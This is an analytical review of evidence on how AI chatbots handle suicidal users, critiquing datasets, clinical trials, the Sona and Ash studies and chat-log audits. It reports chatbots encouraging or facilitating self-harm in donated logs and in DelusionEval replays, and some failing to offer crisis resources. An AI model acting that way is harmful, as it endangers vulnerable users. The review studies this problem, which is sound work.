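The classifier flagged about 51 of the 370 conversations, or 14%. In a random sample of that size, the expansive definition should flag about 18 conversations and the conservative definition at most one. The yes-or-no label used in the check must have been looser than both definitions, unless the sample came from a different pool of conversations.

If so, the 95% specificity belongs to a third definition, and using it to correct the 4.90% is a mistake. The reviewers' labels instead suggest that 4.90% is too low. They judged about 39 of the 370 conversations to be mental-health related (10.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 14%), and by that standard the expansive definition misses about half of the relevant conversations. For the conservative definition, the correction gives −5.8%, which is impossible, so the classifier's specificity under that definition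 must be at least 99.79%. The check can't confirm this, since a sample of 370 would contain about one conversation that met the definition. The 0.21% figure may well be close to the truth, but nobody has validated it.

McBain and colleagues don't report a separate count of suicidal conversations. These conversations may not all be among the 1,317, because a person who mentions suicidal thoughts without asking for help doesn't meet the conservative definition. The researchers recommend that future studies count crisis conversations separately from clinical help-seeking and general emotional talk, which would solve this problem if detection were good enough.

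### What researchers use instead

Most tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal messages use text from sources other than transcript collections. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) merged 12 public datasets about mental health. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PsyCrisis, a set of 608 Chinese messages. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) used social-media posts, most of them from outside any mental-health service.

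| Collection | Who wrote the text, and to whom | Who labelled it | Suicidal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Forum users to each other, clients to counsellors, people to chatbots; part is synthetic | A language model (gpt-4o-mini) | 380 suicidal ideation, 139 self-harm |
| PsyCrisis, by Cai and colleagues | Users of Chinese counselling and social-media sites, to counsellors or other users | A GPT model, then two human annotators | 289 suicide, 115 NSSI |
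| Reddit posts in Goel and colleagues | Members of a suicide support forum, to each other | A classifier that tagged themes such as loneliness | 1,504 posts, all counted because of the forum |
| X posts in Goel and colleagues | X users, to the public | Annotators of the original dataset | 243 self-harm |

All four collections have far more suicidal material than a random sample of chats would. None of them contains a known number of crisis conversations between real people and a chatbot.

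The 12 datasets came from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. An earlier version of the paper, *Between Help and Harm* (2025), lists them and their sizes, which total about 293,000 entries. The largest, with 100,000 entries, is synthetic. Another 66,200 entries come from a collection about suicidal ideation, and about 3,500 come from a set of counselling conversations. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues removed duplicates, blanks and low-quality entries, which left 239,606 user inputs. They drew 206 of these at random to find out which language model labelled best, and 2,046 for the test itself.

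Suicidal ideation makes up 18.6% of the labelled test set, more than a hundred times OpenAI's weekly rate among users. The researchers write that the distribution mirrors real-world prevalence. That may be true in the broad sense that harmless messages outnumber dangerous ones, but the percentages depend on which datasets people uploaded. One of those datasets is about suicidal ideation, and without it the share would presumably be much lower.

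The labels are uncertain as well. Only about 0.5% of the inputs came with labels, and the researchers discarded them all after inspecting some and finding many wrong. Four experts labelled the 206 validation inputs and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when raters always agree. The best language model agreed with the experts slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.65), and it then labelled the whole test set. Most of the disagreement was about whether a message showed an anxiety crisis or no crisis, so the suicidal labels are probably more reliable than the overall kappa suggests. But if suicidal ideation was as common in the validation set as in the test set, only about 38 of the validation messages showed it.

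The researchers also kept only the user's side of each conversation, joined the messages of longer exchanges into one, and truncated anything over 40 messages. As a result, the dataset no longer shows what a chatbot or counsellor replied or how the person reacted. Later users of such a dataset can lose track of its origins. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reuses the 2,046 inputs and describes the 12 sources as real-world data, although a large part of the raw material is synthetic.

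People wrote the PsyCrisis messages. Cai and colleagues started with about 43,000 entries in three Chinese datasets, drawn from the counselling platforms Yixinli and Jiandanxinli and the social networks Weibo and Douban. They selected candidate entries that already had a high-risk label or contained an explicit keyword. A GPT model then grouped similar messages, kept one from each group and sorted the kept messages by type of risk. The model was instructed to choose the suicidal category only when a message clearly stated an intent to die. Two trained annotators then reviewed and classified the sorted messages.

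These steps suit the dataset's aim, which is to test chatbots on varied and unmistakable cases. But they prevent the dataset from showing how common each way of expressing suicidal thoughts is, because a phrase that hundreds of people used may appear only once. They also made people who only hint at suicide less likely to be included. About a third of the messages (204) express hopelessness or emptiness without mentioning suicide or self-harm. Some of those writers may have been suicidal, but the annotators could judge only from the text.

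Goel and colleagues took the Reddit posts from r/SuicideWatch, where people with suicidal thoughts get support from other members, and didn't check whether each author was suicidal. They added 1,500 posts from a dataset for training self-harm detectors and the 243 from X. A person who posts on a suicide forum has already decided to tell strangers about their suicidal thoughts and usually explains the situation in a single post. A chatbot user may not mention such thoughts until the fortieth message of a conversation about something else, and may stop or go on depending on the reply. A chatbot's answer to a forum post is therefore decent evidence of how it handles an open disclosure in a first message, but much weaker evidence of how it handles the rest of a crisis conversation.

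### Why suicidal users are missing

Privacy is the most obvious reason for this scarcity. A chat about suicide may include names, places, diagnoses and family conflicts, and it can identify its author even without the name. Companies therefore have good reason not to publish these conversations, and they also limit access internally. Anthropic used Clio, an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy, to analyse chats for its study of emotional conversations, and tested its definitions by hand on the public WildChat data. OpenAI has only a few people to go through millions of messages, and they can't keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

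Relying on consent also biases the data. Anthropic tests its models on real conversations about suicide and self-harm that users shared through the app's feedback button, so the test includes only people who were willing to press it during or after a crisis. WildChat has a similar problem, since its users knew that others might read what they wrote. Publicly available, de-identified text needs no new consent, and neither McBain and colleagues nor Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had to obtain ethics approval for their studies. Such text is easier to use, but it steers research towards people who disclose in public, who may differ from people who confide in a chatbot because nobody else is there.

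Curators then remove some of what is left. WildChat's general release leaves out conversations that automatic moderation tools flagged as toxic. These tools usually have a category for self-harm, so a count based on that release would miss some of the most explicit crisis conversations. Quality filters can also remove crisis messages. Goel and colleagues excluded texts of fewer than 20 characters, to give the models enough context, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues dropped incomplete posts. Both choices are reasonable for a test, but a person in acute danger may well write something short or unfinished.

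Other conversations end too early to show much. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that paywalls and usage limits can cut off a person in crisis mid-conversation. Claude.ai shows a banner with helplines when its classifier detects possible suicidal ideation. A user who calls one may never return to the chat, and the transcript of that success looks the same as one where the user gave up. OpenAI has begun to reroute sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so a collection of one model's replies may stop when the risk becomes apparent.

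Users who never mention their suicidal thoughts are present in these collections, but nobody can count them. Others give only indirect signs, without stating a plan. In a post from May 2026, OpenAI describes signals of risk that are subtle, spread across messages or hidden in otherwise ordinary conversations. A keyword search will miss most of these. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time, as in the WildChat study, may also miss them if they only become clear over several chats. Some people in distress ask a factual question instead of describing how they feel, and without context a reader can't tell them from a student or a novelist.

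Data is scarcer for some groups than for others. The test set of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues covers English-language messages from adults. PsyCrisis, which its creators believe is the first public Chinese dataset of its kind, has 289 suicidal messages. A test in one language is weak evidence about another, because indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts differ, as do the helplines a chatbot should suggest.

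Teenagers are the most worrying omission, because American adolescents report serious thoughts of suicide about twice as often as adults. Claude.ai requires users to be 18 or older and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors, so its data include only minors who went undetected. The abstract of McBain and colleagues says their study is of adolescents, but the methods describe no selection by age. OpenAI published its first report on teenage use in October 2026. The figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) cover how long teenagers use ChatGPT and how they respond to break reminders, but not how many were suicidal.

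Since August 2026 OpenAI has also had a separate version of ChatGPT for minors. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for teens* describes extra protections on topics such as self-harm, so transcripts from adults may not show how the chatbot responds to a 15-year-old. Users get this version when their account's age information or OpenAI's own estimate puts them under 18. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* says it is unknown how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. Teenagers it misses get the adult version and would be counted as adults in any data sorted by age.

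## Clinical trials and prospective studies

Clinical trials can provide much of the information that chat logs lack. Researchers know who the participants are, can ask about suicidal thoughts with a questionnaire, and can follow up weeks later. But most trials of digital mental-health treatments exclude suicidal people.

### How trials exclude suicidal people

Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues (2025) report in *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* that 60% to 90% of digital depression and anxiety trials excluded people based on suicide risk. The range comes from two earlier reviews. Wilks and colleagues (2016) reviewed trials of computerised treatments for depression and anxiety. About 70% excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts, for example in the past two weeks, 33% excluded people with current thoughts, plans or intent, and nearly 15% excluded people with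 a history such as a past attempt. A trial could use more than one of these criteria. The second review, *A meta-analytic review of randomized clinical trials of online treatments for anxiety* (Bisby and colleagues, 2022), covers 140 trials with 11,021 participants. On average, these trials accepted 46% of the people who were interested, though suicide risk was only one of many reasons people were turned away.

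Digital trials aren't unusually strict about excluding people at risk of suicide. *The Generalizability of Randomized Controlled Trials of Self-Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Johns and Keefe, 2018) found such exclusions in 13 of 21 trials of self-guided online therapy for depression (62%), 9 of 16 trials of face-to-face therapy (56%) and 128 of 170 antidepressant trials (75%). Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues had expected researchers who never meet their participants to be more cautious.

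They also checked whether excluding suicidal people makes treatments look better than they are. Online therapy reduced depression by 0.33 standard deviations on average. Trials that excluded suicidal people found a benefit 0.09 standard deviations larger than other trials did, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.36, so the true difference could be zero or as large as the whole average benefit. In any case, the average depression score can improve even if a few people are harmed.

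Excluding suicidal participants may be getting more common, at least in trials of therapy for anxious children. *How Many Anxious Kids in Community Mental Health Would Be Eligible* found that the share of these trials that excluded children with suicidal ideation rose from 31.8% in 2000–2009 to 46.2% in the 2010s and 85.7% in 2020–2024. These percentages match 7 of 22, 24 of 52 and 6 of 7 trials, so the last figure is probably based on only seven trials.

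### Therabot and newer chatbot trials

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports the first randomised trial of a generative chatbot, one that composes its own replies, as a mental-health treatment. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to Therabot, a chatbot from researchers at Dartmouth College, or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group for all three conditions, after both four and eight weeks.

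The trial's registration entry, which Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders* reproduces, leaves it unclear which suicidal people could take part. It excludes people "currently being treated for active suicidality", as measured with the Columbia scale. Taken literally, this admits suicidal people who are getting no treatment, and about half of American adults with serious thoughts of suicide get none. But the Columbia scale measures thoughts and behaviour rather than treatment, so the researchers may have meant to exclude everyone above a certain score.

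Some participants did express suicidal thoughts. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal ideation, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times, for instance when Therabot had given medical advice. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot also automatically offers a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line when it detects suicidal ideation. Because staff supervised the chatbot, the trial's safety record doesn't carry over to a similar product that runs unsupervised. Dartmouth cautions that no generative agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. A planned 15-person study of a successor, Therabot-CALM, has a clearer and stricter rule. It excludes anyone at moderate to high risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour, according to its listing on Power, a site that matches volunteers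 with trials.

Two newer pilots had even less data on suicidal users. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tested a prototype from the company Spring Health on 125 adults for two weeks. They excluded anyone who answered above "not at all" on item 9 of the PHQ-9. Of 3,406 people who completed the screening, 184 were eligible. It is unknown how many of the others had suicidal thoughts, because the online form stopped at the first criterion a person failed. During the pilot, a deliberately sensitive classifier raised ten alerts, five of them about possible self-harm. Clinicians read the transcripts and found no suicidal thoughts in any of them. The pilot therefore produced no known crisis conversations for evaluating the classifier or the chatbot.

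In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026) gave students in Romania a chatbot built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use between group therapy sessions. They also excluded students with suicidal ideation, but defined it as a score above 1 on item 9, so a student who had such thoughts on several days could still join. They report no adverse events and no inappropriate chatbot interactions among the 17 students who finished. Therapists could read only the conversations that students shared or flagged as inappropriate, and nobody flagged any. The published averages imply about 74 conversations in total. Students shared 31 of them, and 26 of those came from one student.

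After trials exclude suicidal people, reviewers can exclude them again. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a meta-analysis of chatbot trials for depression and anxiety, lists people at risk of suicide among the populations it excludes.

### What "no serious adverse events" can show

A trial that enrols no suicidal people provides no data on the chatbot's failure rate among suicidal users, so the upper confidence bound for that rate is 100%. Trials rarely exclude every suicidal person, but a short trial would seldom record a suicide attempt even if it excluded no one, however the chatbot behaved.

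Researchers followed the 106 people in the Therabot group for eight weeks. If participants attempted suicide at the US adult rate of 0.9% a year, the expected number of attempts would be 0.15, with an 86% chance of none. For the Spring Health pilot, the expected number is 0.04. These figures would be higher for people with depression, who attempt suicide more often than the average adult, but excluding people at risk of suicide lowers them. Researchers also count only the events they hear about, and may never learn why a participant stopped answering.

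A larger trial of the same population is of limited help. By the formula for comparing two chatbots, a trial would need about 2,600 people per group, followed for a year, to detect a doubling of the attempt rate from 0.9% to 1.8%. Among adults with serious thoughts of suicide, roughly one in six attempts suicide in the same year, so a trial would need only about 100 people per group to detect a doubling. No ethics committee would let a trial run until attempts had doubled, but the same arithmetic applies to milder outcomes such as worsening suicidal thoughts. Researchers who exclude suicidal people therefore lose the participants who could provide the most information about safety.

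### Whether to exclude them

Researchers still have good reasons to exclude suicidal people. Someone in danger may need a clinician within minutes, and a remote trial with a small staff may not have one available. A waiting-list control group would leave some suicidal people without the treatment for weeks. Jaroszewski and colleagues favour broader entry, but accept that criteria can be too lenient and that a serious event could lead to an otherwise promising treatment being abandoned. Graupensperger and colleagues excluded suicidal people because nobody had yet evaluated their app for complex clinical needs.

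The main argument against excluding suicidal people from trials is that they use the products anyway. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts before the first conversation. If every trial excludes suicidal users, they first use the product after release, usually with no clinician monitoring them, and the lack of evidence about this group remains a reason to exclude them from the next trial. They also miss any help the treatment could have given them.

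Researchers can run remote trials with suicidal people. *The Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Suicidal Ideation or Behaviors* pooled individual data from eight trials on 1,980 people with suicidal ideation, half of whom were in the treatment groups. An earlier review, *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy to Reduce Suicidal Ideation*, covers six such trials, five of which reported safety procedures such as contacting anyone whose suicidal thoughts passed a set threshold. The trials tested therapy programmes for suicidal ideation rather than general-purpose chatbots, so their results are weak evidence of how a generative chatbot would perform. Excluding suicidal people from a trial seems defensible for a two-week test of a prototype, but it is much harder to defend for a product that suicidal people can already use.

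### Tracking suicidal thoughts in an app trial

Researchers can take a middle course between full exclusion and open entry by admitting people with past or passive suicidal thoughts and continuing to ask about those thoughts. Jaroszewski and colleagues did this in a trial of Perspectives, a smartphone therapy app with human coaches for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. Suicidal thoughts are common in people with this disorder. The researchers screened 107 people and turned away only four for active suicidal thoughts in the past month. Of the 80 participants, 33 had had active suicidal thoughts at some point in their lives, eight had attempted suicide, and 20 had wished to be dead in the past month.

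Each week, the participants answered a question about thoughts of death and suicide. Over the treatment phase, 34 of the 80 (42.5%) gave an answer above zero at least once. Of those 34, 24 said only that life felt empty or that they wondered if it was worth living. The other ten thought of suicide or death several times a week. Twenty participants got worse than they had been in the week before the trial. Nobody reported a suicide plan or an attempt.

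The weekly surveys set off 12 alerts from 11 people. Clinicians reached all but one of them, usually within hours, and judged everyone they reached to be at low risk. The remaining participant didn't answer calls or emails but kept using the app. The researchers eventually withdrew that person from the study because of the lack of response and worsening symptoms.

Screening at the start kept out the most severe cases but not everyone with suicidal thoughts. Researchers who ask about such thoughts only at intake will probably have some participants like these ten without knowing it. The finding that no one attempted suicide is weaker. At the general adult rate, 80 people would be expected to make 0.2 to 0.4 attempts in three to six months, so seeing none would be unsurprising even if the true rate were several times higher. Also, 27.5% of the weekly answers were missing, and people may be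 least likely to fill in a survey in their worst weeks. Participants with a past attempt had eleven times the odds of frequent thoughts about death or suicide, but there were only eight of them, and the 95% interval runs from 2 to 59.

### The Sona study

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to find suicidal users of a generative chatbot and follow them up. The chatbot, Sona, supports general psychological wellbeing by voice or text. The researchers recruited American adults from online research panels, screened them all for suicidal thoughts, and kept those who reported any.

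In phase 1, 784 people downloaded the app and 624 completed the PHQ-9 in it. Any answer above zero on item 9 triggered an alert to clinicians and a message to the participant with crisis lines and a notice that someone would be in touch. The first available clinician phoned the participant, on average 11 minutes later, and went through the ASQ. Anyone who screened positive was supposed to receive a fuller safety assessment and, where needed, a safety plan.

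| | Phase 1 (April 2026) | Phase 2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| Positive on item 9 at the start | 81 (13.0%) | 133 (20.5%) |
| People with any alert | 81 | 172 (26.5%) |
| People whom clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| Completed ASQ assessments | 22 | 71, from 53 people |
| Positive, not acute | 7 | 40 |
| Acute positive | 0 | 1 |

(The phase 1 column covers the first round of calls, and the phase 2 column also includes the following 30 days.)

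Fifteen of the 22 people assessed in phase 1 answered no to all four ASQ questions, although each had reported something on item 9. Item 9 is broader, and some people may also disclose less to a stranger on the phone than on a form. Two of the seven people who screened positive did so because of a past attempt and denied current suicidal thoughts.

Glasner and colleagues worried that too few people in phase 2 would mention suicide to Sona. They therefore used enrichment, deliberately sampling more high-risk cases than occur naturally, and required symptom scores above 5 on the PHQ-9 or a similar anxiety scale. The share of positive screens rose from 13.0% in phase 1 to 20.5% in phase 2. The second figure therefore describes people with symptoms rather than Sona's users in general. The first doesn't describe those users well either, because participants came from research panels and had to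 have a job or health insurance. The usual exclusion, as in the Spring Health criterion, would have removed all 81 people who screened positive in phase 1 and all 133 in phase 2, who were one in five of the phase 2 participants.

The researchers also used a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to screen each transcript after the conversation ended and raise an alert if it detected evidence of suicidal ideation, self-harm or imminent danger to others. Over 30 days the team received 284 alerts, 234 from the questionnaire and 50 from conversations. Clinicians were on duty five days a week. Because the researchers chose when to send the PHQ-9, only 3 of the 234 questionnaire alerts came at a weekend, but 8 of the 50 conversational alerts did. The reported average of 11.5 minutes until the first contact attempt covers the 91 alerts for which the team could calculate a time.

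One of the 71 assessments was acute, meaning that the person was having thoughts of suicide at that moment (1.4%, 95% interval 0.04% to 7.6%). Several people had more than one assessment, and counting by person gives one in 53, with an upper limit of about 10%. This was the only acute case found among the 1,274 people screened across the two phases. At that rate, finding 300 acutely suicidal users would require screening about 380,000 people, although an estimate based on one case could be several times too high or too low.

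### The people nobody reached

The person with the acute result had already triggered an alert at the start of phase 2, when clinicians tried and failed to reach them by phone, email and text. Thirty days later the person triggered another alert and again didn't answer the phone, but replied by text and disclosed current suicidal thoughts and a plan. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, during which the person denied any intent to die. If the study had ended after the first round of outreach, it would have found no acute cases, and this participant would have been counted among the people nobody reached.

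Clinicians did not reach 56 of the 81 people with alerts in phase 1, or 99 of the 172 in phase 2. Another 20 people in phase 2 were reached but didn't complete the ASQ, so 119 of the 172 have no assessment. Without any assumption about those 119, the number of people at acute risk could be anywhere from 1 to 120. The upper end is very implausible, but the study has no data to lower it. Some of the people without an assessment probably saw no need to talk. Others may have been avoiding the call, as Glasner and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also knew before the screening that a worrying answer could lead to contact from a clinician, so some may have hidden suicidal thoughts when they answered.

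Many of the people the outreach failed to reach kept talking to Sona: 48 of 56 in phase 1 and 55 of 99 in phase 2, with 990 further conversations between them. As far as its data show, the study delivered no support to these people other than the chatbot's replies and a list of crisis resources. The study measured alerts, contacts and assessments, but did not assess the quality of those replies. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the outreach made anyone safer.

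### Why 58 out of 58 is different evidence

Glasner and colleagues tested the transcript-reading model separately on CRADLE-Dialogue, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations labelled by four clinical experts. They did not adjust the model to the benchmark. The model flagged all 58 dialogues with ongoing active suicidal ideation and 2 of the 309 without it. With only 58 positive cases, the result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%.

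The benchmark measures agreement with experts who read the same text, so the 58 can't include suicidal people who give no sign of it in what they write. The comparison group also excludes dialogues with a confirmed crisis or a weaker warning sign, so the specificity of 99.4% doesn't cover the ambiguous conversations that cause most of the trouble in practice.

To look for missed cases in the study, the clinicians reviewed the available conversations of participants who had reported thoughts on item 9 or set off a conversational alert. They found no further active suicidal ideation that should have triggered an alert, which is reassuring about people the team already knew to be at risk. But the review left out the 478 phase 2 participants who never had an alert, so verification bias remains, and the researchers say they couldn't quantify how many disclosures the model missed.

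Unlike the benchmark, the study could show what share of suicidal users any transcript-reading detector could find at most, because Phase 2 has both questionnaire answers and chat transcripts from the same people. The limit is the share of the 133 initially positive participants who ever gave Sona a recognisable sign of suicidal thoughts. Glasner and colleagues report the alerts by source but not that share.

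## Audits, donated chats and case records

The Sona team could phone its participants and ask how they were. Researchers who study a chatbot after its release usually have only transcripts, but they can get many more of them, from people who chose to use the product. The audit of Ash by Stamatis and colleagues, one of the largest studies of this kind, covers 20,000 conversations. Other researchers, along with journalists and lawyers, start with chats that came to light because someone was harmed.

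### How the Ash audit worked

Ash, made by Slingshot AI, has two layers of protection. The chatbot is supposed to recognise a crisis and give the user a helpline such as 988, the US crisis line. A separate safety classifier reads the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, regardless of what the chatbot has written.

The researchers sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. An LLM judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it and a third settled any disagreement. The first two agreed 97% of the time.

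| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge flags needed (out of 4 runs) | 1 | 3 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as crisis conversations | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources from either layer | 3 | 0 | 3 |

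The December rule was stricter because the September one had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with.

The classifier missed 80 confirmed crisis conversations. If all 456 of its detections were genuine, that is 15% of the crisis conversations in the judge's set, and the share is higher if some were false alarms. The chatbot made up for nearly all of these known misses by giving crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations, which is good evidence for having two layers.

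The other three were end-to-end failures, and all three involved NSSI. In one, the user typed an ambiguous abbreviation just as the conversation ended. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but didn't give a helpline until two conversations later. In the third, it calmed a user who wanted to self-injure but mentioned no crisis resources, though it had given the same user resources a week earlier and gave them again three days later. This user left feedback saying that the urge had gone away. The conversation counts as a failure because the audit's standard is whether crisis resources appeared, but it may have been a success if judged by what happened to the user.

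### Three failures out of how many?

The paper's main figure for the audit is a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no sign of suicidal ideation or self-injury. The same three failures give very different rates depending on what one divides by:

| Divided by | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 sampled conversations | 0.015% | Known failures among all conversations |
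| 800 flagged by the judge | 0.38% | Known failures among flags, including false alarms |
| 536 (the 80 plus all 456 classifier detections) | 0.56% | Failures among flagged crisis conversations, if every classifier detection was genuine |
| 80 confirmed by clinicians | 3.75% | Failures among crisis conversations that the classifier missed |

The methods section defines the primary measure as a share of clinician-confirmed crisis conversations, which would make it 3.75%. That figure overstates the failure rate because it leaves out every conversation the classifier caught. Among the crisis conversations that the judge flagged, the true rate is between 0.56% and 3.75%, probably near the lower end. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, as the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 3 failures in 536 runs from about 0.1% to 1.6%.

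A banner counts as a success in all of these rates. Clinicians didn't read the 456 conversations that the classifier caught, so the audit doesn't cover what the chatbot wrote in them. Users were probably most explicit in these conversations.

The drop from three failures in September to none in December could be due to chance rather than improvement. If the three failures had been randomly distributed among the 80 confirmed conversations, all three would have been in September about 17% of the time.

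### The blinded sample of 600

The audit up to this point has verification bias because clinicians read only the conversations the judge had flagged. To address this, Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 conversations at random from the 20,000 and gave them to clinicians who didn't know how the judge or the classifier had labelled them. The clinicians found six crisis conversations, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six.

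As calculated earlier, this result puts the upper bound on the chatbot's failure rate at 0.5% of all conversations and 39% of crisis conversations. The 39% rises to 46% with the standard two-sided interval, which the paper uses elsewhere. The researchers publish the same calculation for the LLM judge, which flagged all six crisis conversations. They report its sensitivity as 100%, with an interval from 54.1% to 100%. The chatbot also succeeded in all six, so its success rate has the same interval, which gives the 46% upper bound on its failure rate.

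The 0.5% should be compared with the base rate of crisis conversations, which is six in 600, or 1%. A failure rate of 0.5% of all conversations would mean that Ash fails in half of the crisis conversations. The random sample can't rule that out, although the 77 successes out of 80 are strong evidence against it.

The sample also changes the assessment of the classifier. If 1% of all 20,000 conversations were crisis conversations, there were about 200 of them, and the classifier missed 80, or 40%. The 1% is based on only six cases, so the total could be anywhere from about 75 to 430, and the 40% is a rough guess.

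To allow for failures that the judge missed, the researchers divide the three known failures by the lowest plausible sensitivity, 54.1%, and get 5.5. This assumes that the judge is as good at spotting conversations the chatbot mishandled as ones it handled well. The random sample provides no evidence for this, because the chatbot handled all six conversations behind the sensitivity estimate well. The judge may well miss the same indirect hints that the chatbot misses. Without the assumption, the sample of 600 is compatible with up to about 100 failures in the 20,000 conversations.

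A larger random sample could lower the upper bound on the failure rate in crisis conversations. Lowering it to 5% would take about 60 crisis conversations with no failures, and finding that many would take about 6,000 random conversations at Ash's base rate.

### Why audit real conversations?

Stamatis and colleagues argue that audits should complement tests done before release, some of which nearly every model now passes. Their strongest example is a user who had invented a private code, in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag the messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. A researcher would be unlikely to include such a code in a set of test prompts. An audit also covers the product as people use it, with the banner and other features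 switched on, and gives some idea of how common crisis conversations are.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. They studied only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and these users may differ from the rest in distress or in how much they trust the app. A rare enough kind of failure will probably not appear in the random sample. They make no estimate for users who declined to share data, or for crisis conversations that the judge, the classifier and the clinicians all missed. They measured how the product behaved but have no data on whether users got better.

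Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash, and it has funded research by a fifth. They did publish and describe the three failures, which a company could have kept to itself. But the transcripts are private, for good reason, so outsiders can't check the 80 labels or judge whether the chatbot's replies were any good beyond providing the helpline number.

### Chats donated by people who were harmed

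Outsiders can ask users for their chats directly. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some answered a public survey, some came through a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. The logs contain 391,562 messages, 31% of them from one person's chats. The longest conversation has 5,067 messages.

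The researchers were studying delusions, so they left out logs that showed no sign of them. A language model labelled every message for 28 features, including whether the user expressed suicidal thoughts. It flagged 81 such messages, and two researchers confirmed 69 of them. Only three of the 19 people had five or more of these messages.

Even in logs from people who came forward because of harm, suicidal messages are 0.018% of the total, which is lower than OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% for ordinary ChatGPT traffic. This is probably because OpenAI includes implicit signs, while Moore and colleagues looked for explicit statements and set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. They reviewed every flagged message but only small random samples of the others, so their count of 69 is best read as a minimum.

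Within three messages of a suicidal statement, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4%. In 9.9% of cases, or about seven, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. This last figure is the least reliable. The researchers checked the users' suicidal messages by hand, but a language model labelled the chatbot's replies. Human raters reviewed ten replies that the model had labelled as facilitating self-harm, and a majority agreed with the label for only three. The 69 suicidal messages also come from a handful of people, so one user's bad relationship with one chatbot could account for much of the 9.9%.

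The logs are more useful for showing how these conversations develop over months, with suicidal statements scattered among romance, invented physics and talk of AI consciousness. One person in the study came to believe that an AI company was committing genocide, and later died by suicide. Someone writing test prompts about suicide would probably not think of that background, and a reader who saw only one of the person's messages might not understand it.

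### Replaying the chats to newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned these logs into a test. They cut the transcripts into histories of up to 20 messages and kept 589 histories from 18 people. The model under test receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which an LLM judge scores. The researchers then discard that reply and repeat the process at the user's next message in the original transcript.

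Most of the 589 histories are about subjects other than self-harm. The researchers chose 40 because the original chatbot discouraged self-harm and 21 because it facilitated it. A history can be in both groups, so they chose between 40 and 61 (7% to 10%) for this subject. The 40 come from six people and the 21 from five, and some people may be in both groups. The total of 589 is therefore a very misleading guide to how much the test can show about suicidal users.

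| | Replies that discourage self-harm | Replies that facilitate self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 0.0% |

(The two columns use different histories.)

A low number in the first column isn't necessarily bad, because the judge scored a reply to every user message in the history, including messages unrelated to self-harm. Both columns are still needed. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, never facilitated self-harm in this test, but it also hardly ever discouraged it.

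The zeros in the second column are each based on about 200 replies. If those replies were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the true rate at 1.5%. But they concern five people, and counting each person as one case raises the upper bound to 45%. The appropriate bound is somewhere in between, depending on how alike each person's messages are.

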